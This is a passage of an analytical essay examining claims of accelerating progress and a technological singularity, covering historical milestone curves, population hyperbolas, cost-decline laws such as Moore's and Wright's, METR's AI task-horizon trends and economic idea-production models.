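On both lists, the gap between each event and the next is half the time from that event to the chronicler's own day. The points therefore fall exactly on a diagonal, even though the pace of events in the town never changed. Because gaps that keep halving add up to a finite total, extrapolating the lists gives a singularity in 1800 for the first and in 2000 for the second.

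Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, raised this problem in his blog post *The Singularity Is Always Near*. The blogger Kevin Drum had noticed that Kurzweil's chart stopped about thirty years before the present. When Drum extended the line, the singularity was already due. Kelly added that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, it too would have shown the singularity about to happen.

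Kelly is right if each generation draws up its own list, but he goes too far in claiming that any graph of this kind must have its singularity at the present. With a fixed list, one can try different endpoints and keep the one that brings the points closest to a straight line. Measuring the second chronicler's events from 2100 instead of 2000, for example, would bend the lower end of the line. A fit can therefore identify a definite date, though in the town example that would only be the date when the chronicler was writing.

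### How the real lists were chosen

Kurzweil expected people to object that he had picked the events himself. He replied that fifteen lists from different sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History, show the same acceleration, so the line doesn't depend on his choice. Modis merged the overlapping events into a single list of "canonical milestones", which also fell on a line.

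The fifteen lists are good evidence that Kurzweil didn't invent the pattern, but using many lists doesn't remove a bias that all of them share, such as giving recent events too much weight. The lists also overlap, because Modis compiled two of them from most of the others.

Modis's milestones, which Korotayev reprints with their dates, show how the bias arises. One entry, dated 430 million years ago, covers the Cambrian explosion and the first vertebrates, land plants, trees, insects, amphibians and reptiles, which were spread over more than 200 million years. Closer to the present, the domestication of fire and techniques for starting a fire are separate milestones. Splitting the older entry would have produced several short gaps where the line predicts a long one.

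The list also leans towards our own branch of the tree of life. After the first mammals come the first flowering plants, and then primates, apes, the first orangutan, the split from chimpanzees, and human beings. The first orangutan is included because orangutans are our relatives, while the first beetle is left out. A cluster of recent milestones on such a list doesn't show that evolution sped up, just as knowing more about our grandparents than about our ancestors in 1500 doesn't show that family life has sped up.

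The fit also depends on how Modis grouped the earliest milestones. His first is the origin of the Milky Way, ten billion years ago, and his second is the origin of life, four billion years ago. The six-billion-year gap between them fits the line well, but Modis put the formation of the earth in the same entry as the origin of life. If he had listed the earth's formation separately, at about 4.5 billion years ago, the gap before life would have been roughly half a billion years, far below the line.

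Modis became one of Kurzweil's sharpest critics after a forecasting journal asked him and four other members of its editorial board to review the book. *The Singularity Myth* calls the book a kind of "para-science" and faults Kurzweil for vague definitions, unchecked data and missing estimates of uncertainty. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* estimates that if growth follows an S-curve, as Modis believes, then growth after the "knee", where Kurzweil thinks it becomes explosive, will add only about ten times what came before.

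The criticism of Kurzweil's methods is fair, but Modis's alternative depends on similar data. Fitting an S-curve to a selected list of milestones is no more reliable than fitting a hyperbola to it.

### Panov's and Korotayev's hyperbolas

Alexander Panov, a physicist at Moscow State University, made a separate list of "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life to the information revolution of about 1950. Panov (2005), in *Scaling law of the biological evolution*, fits their dates with this formula:

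$$t_n = t^* - \frac{T}{\alpha^n}$$

Here *tₙ* is the date of revolution number *n*, *T* is about four billion years, and *t*\* is the date that the revolutions approach as *n* grows. Panov found that α was 2.67, so each phase of evolution is 2.67 times shorter than the one before. With these values, the formula puts the first three revolutions after the origin of life at about 1.5 billion, 560 million and 210 million years ago. Panov dates them to 1.5 billion, 570 million and 235 million years ago.

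His result for *t*\* was 2004, give or take 15 years, which he took to mean that a four-billion-year cycle was near its end. He warned that the formula was only a description and could not support serious predictions about the far future, and he admitted that there is "no exact method" for selecting the revolutions.

Korotayev compared this list with Modis's. He turned each gap into a rate, so that a gap of 100 years, for example, became 0.01 milestones a year. Then he fitted a curve to each set of rates:

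| | Modis's list | Panov's list |
|---|---|---|
| Milestones | 27 | 20 |
| Milestones per year in year *t* | 2.054/(2029 − *t*)^1.003 | 1.886/(2027 − *t*)^1.01 |
| *R*² | 0.9989 | 0.9991 |

*R*² is the share of variation in the data that a fitted curve accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit. Both exponents are so close to 1 that he could drop them. For Modis's list, the formula gives about one milestone per century around 1829 and one per thousand years around the year 29.

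Korotayev seriously doubted the choice and dating of the milestones until he saw how closely Modis's and Panov's curves matched. The two men had worked without knowing of each other and shared no sources. Modis used works in English, while most of Panov's sources were Russian. Korotayev concluded that the acceleration was a real regularity covering four billion years.

### What a high *R*² shows

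These *R*² values are less impressive than they look. The gaps run from billions of years down to decades, so an error of a factor of two hardly affects the fit. Panov says each of his dates could move by up to 30% without mattering.

In Modis's list, each milestone is between 1.5 and 4 times as long ago as the next, with one exception at the recent end. That spacing is enough to produce the fit. If the ratios varied at random between those limits over the same span of time, *R*² would typically be about 0.998. Even dates scattered at random along a logarithmic scale would give about 0.97. So the high *R*² shows that the compilers chose milestones spaced fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, but not whether major events in history were spaced that way, because nobody set a rule for what counts as a milestone before choosing them.

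The agreement between the two lists is weaker evidence than it seems, because Korotayev also found that they contain rather different events. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov seven, and few of the dates match. If that period had real turning points, two careful compilers should have found mostly the same ones. Modis and Panov more likely shared a habit of spacing events, since their different events produced almost the same curve.

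The fitted date also depends on the method. Panov's own calculation gave 2004 for nearly the same data from which Korotayev got 2027.

People's tools have clearly changed more in the last two centuries than in any two centuries of the Stone Age. But the lists can't show how much the pace of change has increased, or whether bacteria and computers belong on the same curve.

### Testing the curves against dates

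Panov's curve can be tested by extending it back to the time before life. When he did this, he found that the chemical evolution leading to the first cells should have taken five to seven billion years. According to the estimate he cites, it took less than 0.2 billion years on Earth, about thirty times less. Panov called this a sharp anomaly and, to explain it, proposed that most of the chemistry had happened on older planets and that life then travelled to Earth. This is possible, but he had no separate evidence for it, and the simpler explanation is that the curve doesn't hold that far back.

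The predictions are doing no better. Korotayev's formula for Modis's list implies about five milestones between 2000 and October 2026, and almost one a year by now. His formula for Panov's list implies several a year. Each should be on the scale of the invention of agriculture or the steam engine. Artificial intelligence may well qualify, but it is hard to name four more.

Modis made a similar check in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2020). He reports that an exponential trend would have produced milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that he saw none. On his S-curve, the next milestone falls around 2033, possibly as a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. A defender of acceleration could argue that the smartphone or gene editing was one of the missing milestones, and AI has advanced so much since 2020 that part of Modis's cluster may have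 come early.

Korotayev, whose curves fit best, doesn't expect the singularity that Kurzweil forecast from his own chart. He thinks the dates near 2027 and 2029 mark a turning point after which change slows, and that the slowdown began decades ago.

Henry Adams predicted that his law of acceleration, which Fisher and Severini trace to the doubling of coal output, would produce a vertical line by 2025. But steady doubling never produces a vertical line, and coal output didn't keep up that pace. World output has risen only about tenfold since 1900, or a little over three doublings.

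### Doomsday on 13 November 2026

World population gives a fairer test, because nobody has to decide which people count as milestones. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published an article in *Science* called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They had found that population since the year 1 fitted a hyperbola:

$$N = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

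*N* is the number of people in year *t*. When *t* reaches 2026.87 (13 November 2026), the formula divides by zero and the population becomes infinite. The table compares the formula with rounded United Nations figures, the last of which is a projection.

| Date | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion |
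| 7 October 2026 | about 1,700 billion | 8.3 billion |

The formula has already failed, though the doomsday it predicted is still five weeks away as of early October 2026. It forecast well for forty years and was within about 12% in 2000, but by 2020 it was wrong by a factor of more than three.

Korotayev tested a simplified version of the formula on population figures from 1000 to 1970 and got an *R*² of 0.996. Actual growth began to leave the hyperbolic path in the early 1970s, which could not have been predicted from the close fit.

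Someone who knew how population grows could have seen that the formula had to fail, because by 2020 it required growth of about 14% a year. Every woman of childbearing age would have had to give birth roughly every twenty months. The trend ended because people had fewer children as they became richer and better educated. Korotayev says that von Foerster and his colleagues never expected an infinite population and were really arguing that a very old pattern of growth was about to end, which would make them right.

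This case also complicates Kelly's criticism. Slate Star Codex Abridged's *1960* points out that a Roman, a Victorian or a Soviet citizen who extrapolated the economic data of his own time would have predicted a singularity in the early twenty-first century, as Kurzweil did. The predicted date did not move with the observer. That makes hyperbolic growth before 1960 a much more serious regularity than the milestone chart, even though the figures for ancient times are rough. Economists explain this growth by a feedback in which more people have more ideas and better technology supports more people.

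But the trend ended after many centuries. In Popper's terms, it depended on the condition that people who could feed more children would have them. The end of population growth doesn't by itself end technological progress, but it shows that even a very long record of a trend can't replace knowledge of the conditions behind it.

### Recent defences of a single process

Some writers still argue that a single acceleration runs through life and society. Nazaretyan, in *Mega-History and the 21st century singularity puzzle*, says that Australian, Russian and American researchers independently calculated a global turning point near the middle of this century. Korotayev checked whether they agreed and found little support for the claim. The Australian, Graeme Snooks, had not calculated a singularity date. The American, Kurzweil, had not extended the hyperbola mathematically, and the Russian, Panov,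 had calculated 2004.

*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, by the physicists Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024), is a more careful attempt that offers a mechanism as well as a curve. It starts from the idea that new things are combinations of existing ones. Three parts can be used in seven ways: singly, in three different pairs, or all together. Four parts can be used in fifteen ways, and five in thirty-one. Each new part roughly doubles the possibilities, so if a fixed share of them succeed, the gap between successes roughly halves each time, as it did on the chroniclers' lists.

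In the version for milestones, larger combinations are less likely to succeed. With *M* milestones already reached, new ones arrive at the rate

$$\frac{dM}{dt} \approx \nu(1 + \alpha)^M$$

where ν sets the time scale and α, unrelated to Panov's, sets how much each milestone speeds up the next. Fitting the model to Modis's list gives α = 0.67, and Panov's type of list gives 0.84. Each milestone would therefore raise the rate by 67% or 84%.

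This improves on fitting a curve without explaining it, and it suits inventions, since someone who has a wheel and an engine can build a car. It is much less clear how the model could apply to milestones such as the origin of the Milky Way, the Cambrian explosion and democracy, which aren't parts that can be combined. Bellina and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no specific mechanism behind these transitions, so they assume that any combination can matter, and the hyperbola follows from that assumption.

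They are also cautious about the singularity, which appears only when they treat time as continuous. If the model moves forward in separate steps, growth is explosive but the total is finite at every date. They warn that their fitted values can't support long-term predictions.

Korotayev thinks population growth and milestones follow connected laws, and cites a calculation by Alexey Fomin that population grew by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.8 between one of Panov's revolutions and the next. Bellina and colleagues argue that it is a mistake to treat them as one process. The hyperbola describes the total number of people but only the rate at which new milestones arrive, and the total number of milestones grows far more slowly. Fomin's comparison also covers only human history, so it can't extend the curve back to the first cells.

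Their model of population also has a weakness, because they assume that growth depends on the number of possible pairs of people, which quadruples when the population doubles. But a town with twice as many people has only about twice as many couples. Feedback between people and ideas is a more plausible source of the hyperbola.

The paper's most direct record of technology, the number of United States patents, doesn't follow a hyperbola. Patents grew very quickly until about 1860 and roughly exponentially after that. The number of distinct technological categories among them rose roughly linearly until 1980. So milestones, population and patents follow different curves even within one paper.

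In *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, Erden (2025) calls an AI-driven singularity a "grounded prospect" based on how machines learn, without using any of these curves. Erden argues that current neural networks lose old knowledge when they train on something new, and that engineers can't take them apart and modify them as they can other machines. Erden thinks ideas from evolutionary developmental biology, which studies how changes in development produce new bodies, could help overcome both problems. Engineers can test these ideas by building the systems.

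## Measured regularities in how technologies improve

Researchers have gathered cost records for dozens of products, from transistors to milk. Like population figures, these records don't depend on anyone's choice of milestones, and many of them show costs falling at a fairly steady rate for years or decades. This regularity seriously weakens step 2 of the objection, which says that technological progress has no established law.

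### Two laws of falling cost

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. He changed this in 1975 to every two years, and people now call the slower version Moore's law. Researchers also use the name for a broader claim, that the cost of a technology falls by the same percentage every year:

$$c(t) = c_0 e^{-mt}$$

Here *c*₀ is the starting cost, *t* is time in years and *m* is the rate of decline.

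Wright's law is older. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of an aircraft falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production, the total number built so far, doubles. If *x* is cumulative production and *c*₁ is the cost of the first unit, then

$$c(x) = c_1 x^{-w}$$

Unit cost typically falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, according to *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009). This makes *w* about 0.32. If the first unit costs $1,000, the second costs $800, the fourth $640 and the eighth $512. After ten doublings, the 1,024th unit costs $1,000 × 0.8¹⁰, or about $107. Another ten doublings would cut the cost to about $12, but the factory would have to build more than a million units.

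Wright was thinking of one factory building one model. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that he considered only better ways of manufacturing a fixed design. People now apply his law to whole industries, where the designs change too.

The two laws have very different implications for Moravec and Kurzweil. Under Moore's law, costs fall over time whatever anyone does, but under Wright's law they stop falling when production stops. A version of Moore's law that held for every technology would therefore come close to the guarantee that, according to the objection, is missing. Wright's law offers no such guarantee unless people keep buying.

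### Why the two laws are hard to tell apart

Devendra Sahal showed in 1979 that Wright's law can look exactly like Moore's. Suppose cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate *g*, so that *x* = *x*₀*e*^(*gt*). Putting this into Wright's law gives

$$c = c_1 x_0^{-w} e^{-wgt}$$

which is Moore's law with *m* = *wg*. For example, if production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost falls by about 7% every year. Someone who plotted cost against the date would find a perfect Moore's law, even though the date itself had no effect.

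The laws predict different costs only when the growth rate of production changes. If production started doubling every eighteen months, costs would fall by about 14% a year under Wright's law, but still by 7% under Moore's law.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested Sahal's formula on 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). They estimated *w* directly from costs and production, then compared it with *m*/*g*, the value Sahal's formula predicts. The two values nearly matched across the data. Cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, so we can't tell from these records whether costs fell because time passed or because factories made more.

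### How well the laws forecast

Nagy and colleagues also tested the laws by fitting each formula to the data available at earlier dates and comparing its forecasts with what happened next. Their records, which spanned 10 to 39 years each, covered chemicals, computer hardware, energy and a few other products.

"Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress" compared six formulas for predicting technology costs. They included Moore's law, Wright's law, and Wright's law with a one-year delay. A fourth, from an engineer named Goddard, used annual production, assuming that costs fall because larger factories are more efficient. The other two combined these ideas. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's formula did worse over short periods. The formula that combined Moore's and Wright's laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers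 dropped it from the final comparison.

Even good formulas give much less certain forecasts further ahead. Using data through 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, explain why the errors grow. They treat cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by an average amount, the drift, plus a random shock. A bad year for solar panels, such as one with a shortage of silicon, raises the starting point for every later year. In the simplest version of their model, the expected squared error of a forecast *τ* years ahead is

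$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

*K* is the size of a typical yearly shock, and *m* is now the number of past yearly changes the forecaster used to estimate the drift. The first term comes from shocks that haven't happened yet. The second comes from a small error in the estimated drift, which repeats every year. The table lists the typical error, found by taking the square root, as a multiple of *K*.

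| Years ahead | Using 5 past changes | Using 20 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 6.3 |

Farmer and Lafond tested the model with more than 6,000 forecasts, each based on only five past changes. The errors grew with time as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as expected. They corrected for this by assuming that good years tend to follow good years and bad years tend to follow bad ones. This added one number to the model, which they chose to match the data. The model then described the errors for technologies as different as polystyrene and memory chips.

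Solar panels cost 82 cents per watt in 2013. If the cost kept falling at about 10% a year, it would be about 15 cents in 2030. The model gives a probability of about 5% that the cost in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013. This is a much better forecast than an extrapolated trend line alone, because it includes a tested estimate of its likely error.

However, the test was easier for the model than a real forecast would have been. Farmer and Lafond removed 13 of their 66 technologies whose costs had not fallen significantly over the full record, and a forecaster in 1975 couldn't have known which ones to remove.

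In forecasts more than eleven years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted, although few records were long enough to test this. If technology in general were accelerating, as Kurzweil argues, progress should have been faster than predicted. Computing may be an exception, since several studies find that it sped up over many decades, as the early part of Kurzweil's chart also suggests.

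Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) studied when Wright's law should predict better than Moore's in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* They added random shocks to Wright's law and tested it on 51 products. If production grows at a constant rate, the two laws have the same expected error. Wright's law has an advantage only when the growth of cumulative production varies a lot. It rarely does, because cumulative production is a running total, and one bad month barely changes the total for a factory that has already made a million radios.

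### How much the rates differ

The records share a rough shape, but their rates are very different. The table converts some of Farmer and Lafond's estimates into yearly percentages.

| Technology | Average yearly change in cost | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | −57% | 10 months |
| Hard disks | −44% | 14 months |
| Transistors | −39% | 17 months |
| Solar panels | −10% | 7 years |
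| Polystyrene | −6% | 12 years |
| Milk (United States) | −2% | 35 years |
| Crude oil | No significant change | – |
| Nuclear electricity | Rising | – |

Solar and nuclear power both came into use in the late 1950s. Since then, solar panels have become more than 2,000 times cheaper, while nuclear electricity has become two or three times more expensive. Nobody could have predicted this difference from a general law of technological progress.

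Technologies that improve faster are also less predictable. In Farmer and Lafond's data, they have larger yearly shocks. Farmer and Lafond suggest that investors may accept more risk in return for faster progress, or that fast progress amplifies fluctuations, but they don't know the cause.

Cost records cover only a small part of technology, so Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, estimated improvement rates from patents instead. They sorted about five million American patents from 1976 to 2015 into 1,757 fields, each combining a purpose with a body of knowledge. They then measured how often each field's patents lay on citation paths connecting earlier inventions with later ones, a property called centrality. Among 30 technologies with known improvement rates, those with more central patents had improved faster. They used this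 relationship to estimate the rates of all the other fields.

Estimated improvement rates range from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 228.8% for software that manages computer networks. The average is 19%, but more than 60% of the fields improve by less than 12.5% a year. Only 201 improve faster than integrated circuits, whose estimated rate is 36.5%. The twenty fastest fields all involve software, and the slowest include candles, handles and hammocks.

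The broad picture is believable because it resembles the spread in the cost records, but the figures for individual fields are much less certain. In the equation that Singh and colleagues use, raising a field's average centrality by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplies its estimated rate by about 1.9. The highest estimates are for software, where researchers have rarely measured performance over long periods. The method also gives each field a single constant rate, so it can't test whether improvement is exponential.

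The number of patents in a field, a rough measure of research effort, explains only about 2% of the variation in how fast fields improve. Drugs are the second-largest field but improve by only about 7% a year. More research may speed up progress within a field, but it doesn't explain why network software improves so much faster than medicine.

### Linked parts and bottlenecks

McNerney and colleagues offer an explanation for the shape of Wright's law and the differences in rates. Their model begins with a product with one part, whose cost *c* is between 0 and 1. An engineer tries a new version with a random cost in the same range and keeps it only if it is cheaper.

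The probability of finding a cheaper version is *c*, and a cheaper version saves *c*/2 on average. Each attempt therefore saves *c* × *c*/2 = *c*²/2 on average. When the cost is 0.5, that is 0.125 per attempt, but when the cost has dropped to 0.1, it is only 0.005. The exact solution is that after *t* attempts the expected cost is

$$c(t) = \frac{1}{1+t}$$

The expected cost falls to 0.1 after nine attempts and to 0.01 after 99. In the long run, each doubling of the number of attempts halves the cost, which is Wright's law with attempts in place of production.

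In most products, changing one part affects others. A more powerful car engine, for example, may need a stronger gearbox and a larger radiator. If each change affects *d* parts, including the one the engineer set out to change, the new combination has to be cheaper in total. As costs fall, that quickly becomes less likely, and in the long run

$$c \propto t^{-1/(\gamma d)}$$

where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single part. With γ = 1, doubling the number of attempts cuts the cost by 50% if parts are independent, by 21% if each change affects three parts, and by 7% if it affects ten. The middle figure is close to the 20% that is typical of real products. The total number of parts makes no difference to this long-run rate, so a machine with thousands of parts can still improve quickly if engineers can change them separately.

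When some parts of a product are harder to change than others, the one that improves most slowly eventually makes up most of the cost. The product then improves in rare jumps, whenever someone finds a better version of that part. If several parts improve equally slowly, the jumps average out and progress looks smooth.

This is a full mechanism, because it explains how the curve arises and which designs should improve fastest. McNerney and colleagues suggest testing it by comparing cost records with the charts engineers already draw to show which parts affect which others. They don't carry out the test, which would be difficult because nobody can measure γ directly and companies rarely count their failed attempts. They also acknowledge that real engineers know some science and don't pick new designs at random.

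The model works by varying a product at random and keeping what succeeds, which makes it the closest thing in this research to natural selection. The product improves along a power law, like the fitness of Lenski's bacteria, and progress slows, so the model doesn't support the idea that such a process speeds up. If each change affects three parts, halving the cost takes eight times as many attempts. A company that made the same number of attempts every year would reach half its first-year cost in year 8, a quarter in year 64 and an eighth in year 512. Steady exponential improvement requires the number of attempts, or their quality, to keep rising.

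### What war production showed

Wright's law is often a reason for governments to subsidise new technologies, on the theory that making more of them will make them cheaper. But costs and production could also be linked in reverse, because cheaper goods sell better and factories make more of them. Costs could also fall for unrelated reasons while production happens to grow. Lafond and colleagues cite research showing that some technologies improved a great deal before anyone sold them, when there was hardly any production to learn from.

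The Second World War offers a way to separate these causes. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, studied American military production, where orders depended much more on the fighting than on price. Production rose very quickly and later fell, so cumulative production did not follow the smooth exponential that makes the effects of experience and time indistinguishable in peacetime.

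Ford began making the M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached a peak of 400 a month that September, and had cut production sharply by the following spring. The hours of labour per vehicle kept falling even after the cut, which suggests that the number of vehicles already built mattered more than the current scale of production.

The researchers collected 152 monthly records of labour productivity for ships, aircraft and vehicles, changes in unit cost for more than 500 military products, and price indices for ten categories of contract. They found that experience and a general trend over time each accounted for roughly half of the average fall in cost. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), the journal version published two years later, reports the same rough split.

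Half of the average fall in costs, then, depended on orders for the goods. The other half, the time trend, did not depend on that particular product. It includes everything else that helped factories during those years, such as better machine tools or ideas from other industries. People had to produce those too, so the passage of time alone does not explain the fall.

"Experience" can also include more than workers' learning. Peter Thompson found that investment in equipment explained much of the savings in building Liberty ships, the standard American cargo ships of the war. Earlier economists, with poorer data, had credited most of those savings to workers' learning. Lafond and colleagues say they can't separate learning from research or other things that grow with production in their data, and they warn that some products responded to experience far more than others. Their study is good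 evidence that large orders can make products cheaper, but a subsidy for any particular product could still fail.

### Whether these are laws

The general form of Moore's law does not hold for all technologies. The price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-term trend. Farmer and Lafond explain that this limits how far the cost of coal power can fall, because fuel makes up about 40% of that cost and typical plants already turn about a third of the fuel's energy into electricity. Even doubling that efficiency would only halve the fuel needed, while the cost of solar panels halves in about seven and a half years.

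Limiting the law to technologies that improve would make it apply only where it had already succeeded. A more useful condition would identify improving technologies in advance, for instance as products whose cost doesn't depend much on scarce materials. This might work well as a rule of thumb, but it wouldn't give the rate of improvement, which nobody can yet derive for a new product before seeing some of its record.

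Wright's law is closer to a real law because it ties improvement to growing production and predicts what will happen if that growth changes. It can fail when the product has to change. According to *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010), the cost of Ford's Model T followed Wright's law quite well for a time. The law could have given a good estimate of the cost of the next million Model Ts, but buyers came to prefer newer cars, and Ford stopped making the Model T in 1927.

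The laws have had less success when extended to whole economies. *Technological knowledge progress* tests several of them on 66 developing and emerging economies between 1995 and 2017 and finds mixed evidence. There, Goddard's formula implies that the rate of progress doubles in a little over five years, while Wright's law implies that slow learning delays the doubling by 18 years. The failure of Wright's law at this scale shows that the regularity hasn't carried over to technology as a whole, but it doesn't refute Wright, who wrote about aircraft factories.

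Moore's original law about chips lasted partly because the industry worked to keep it going. From the early 1990s until 2016, chip companies published roadmaps showing how small chip features would need to be in each coming generation. Firms that made lenses, chemicals and production machines used these roadmaps to decide what to develop and when. Such predictions can be very accurate because companies work to meet them, but they depend on the companies being able and willing to pay for what the plan requires. Research spending on chips rose steeply over the same period.

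Step 2 of the objection is therefore too strong if it means that technological progress has no testable regularities. Farmer and Lafond's formula for forecast errors works across dozens of technologies, and anyone can apply it to a product outside their sample. But it covers only the cost of things people already make, so Popper's point that discoveries are unpredictable still applies to machines that could replace people.

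### The doubling time of AI task horizons

A widely quoted curve for AI comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures the length of the tasks an AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or computer security.

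In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates based on more and longer tasks. The doubling time depended heavily on the trend's starting point. The last column of the table extends each trend two years from the model Claude Opus 4.5, which was released in November 2025 and had an estimated horizon of 320 minutes.

| Trend fitted to models since | Doubling time | Horizon after two more years |
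|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (about seven months) | 70 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 250 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 1,600 hours |

The first row gives a forecast of tasks that take less than two working weeks, and the last gives a forecast of tasks that take about forty working weeks. All the forecasts use data from the same table and differ only in how much of the past they include.

Part of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. With the older set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new set lowered the estimates for early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. But the new tasks alone didn't create the pattern, because the doubling time gets shorter on both sets when the trend is measured from a later date. The estimates for recent models are also uncertain. METR's range for Opus 4.5 is 170 to 729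 minutes, and it had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

Farmer and Lafond's cost forecasts improved as they used longer records, which supports the 196-day figure only if the underlying rate is stable. If AI companies have found a faster way to improve their systems, the older data are misleading. The recent speed-up could then continue, or fade once the new methods have produced most of the gains they can. In METR's original tests, on models up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. A doubling time that keeps shrinking would suggest a hyperbola, but two years of faster growth are too few to distinguish that pattern from a temporary spurt.

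The rate also depends on what one measures. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tests systems on 43 benchmarks without letting them write out their reasoning. Under this condition, the best systems can answer questions that take people about three minutes, and this horizon has doubled only about once a year since 2019. This slower rate describes what a model can do in a single step, while the faster one includes what it gains from working through a problem, so neither is the true speed of AI progress.

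METR has revised the numbers since January. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates with new results, records that METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took its figures from METR's data file on 6 October, gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 4.9 hours, down from 5.3. It also reports that the latest entry in METR's update log was still from 8 May.

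In that entry, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The 196-day trend would not have reached 16 hours until about October, so systems have probably been improving faster than that trend. It is hard to say how much faster, because all three trends have now passed the point where measurements are reliable.

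## Whether knowledge speeds up its own growth

Extending METR's trends won't settle how fast AI will improve, so a forecaster can look instead at what drives the improvement. One possible driver is feedback, where existing knowledge helps people, and now machines, find more. Kurzweil derived his law by assuming a particular strength for this feedback, which economists have tried to measure.

### One equation, three outcomes

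Economists describe the growth of knowledge with an idea production function. A common version is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta S A^{\varphi}$$

*A* is the stock of knowledge, *S* is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent φ measures how existing knowledge affects the rate of new discoveries. If φ is 0, it has no effect. If φ is 1, doubling knowledge doubles the rate at which the same researchers add to it, as in Kurzweil's equations. If φ is between 0 and 1, doubling knowledge raises that rate but less than doubles it. If φ is negative, discoveries come more slowly as knowledge grows.

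Suppose *A* starts at 1, research effort never changes, and δ*S* is 0.1. Knowledge then grows at 10% a year at first, whatever φ is.

| φ | Knowledge after *t* years | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + 0.05*t*)² | 8.3 years | 11.7 years | 16.6 years |
| 1 | *e*^(0.1*t*) | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years |
| 1.5 | 1/(1 − 0.05*t*)² | 5.9 years | 4.1 years | 2.9 years |

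With φ at 1.5, the formula reaches infinity in year 20. After five years the three stocks of knowledge are 1.56, 1.65 and 1.78, which would be hard to tell apart. After nineteen years they are 3.8, 6.7 and 400.

Steady exponential growth from a fixed number of researchers requires φ to be exactly 1. Growth eventually slows if φ is 0.95 and accelerates without limit if φ is 1.05. When φ is below 1, growth can stay steady only if research effort keeps rising.

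### What more researchers did for growth

Paul Romer and other economists who built growth models around 1990 set φ at 1. The growth rate of knowledge is then δ*S*, so a country that doubles its researchers should double its growth rate. *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones 1995) showed that this prediction doesn't fit the record of industrialised countries. The number of scientists and engineers doing research in the United States had grown more than fivefold since the early 1950s, but productivity growth had not sped up.

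Jones proposed a modified model, which amounts to setting φ below 1. The growth rate of knowledge is δ*SA*^(φ−1), so it falls as knowledge accumulates unless research effort rises fast enough to compensate. The two balance when

$$g = \frac{n}{1-\varphi}$$

where *g* is the growth rate of knowledge and *n* is the growth rate of research effort. If φ is 0.5 and effort grows 2% a year, knowledge grows 4% a year. Research effort can't outgrow the population forever, so in this model long-run growth depends on population growth.

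More researchers still help. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, explains that in models based on ideas, a larger population raises either the long-run growth rate or the long-run level of income. When φ is below 1, it raises the level. In the φ = 0.5 case above, doubling the number of researchers at the start raises growth from 10% to 20% a year. A century later, knowledge is growing at 1.8% a year with the larger team and 1.7% with the smaller one, but the larger team has more than three times as much knowledge.

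Jones (2002) reports that the share of American workers doing research tripled between 1950 and 1993, while schooling also rose. Neither can rise indefinitely, so part of America's past growth may have been temporary.

Some economists defended φ = 1 by pointing out that a growing economy makes more kinds of product. If five times as many researchers work on five times as many products, the effort on each product stays the same, and so should the growth rate. Research productivity within one product should then hold steady. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, looked at individual products, industries and firms and found it falling sharply. By the time of their study, keeping Moore's law going took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

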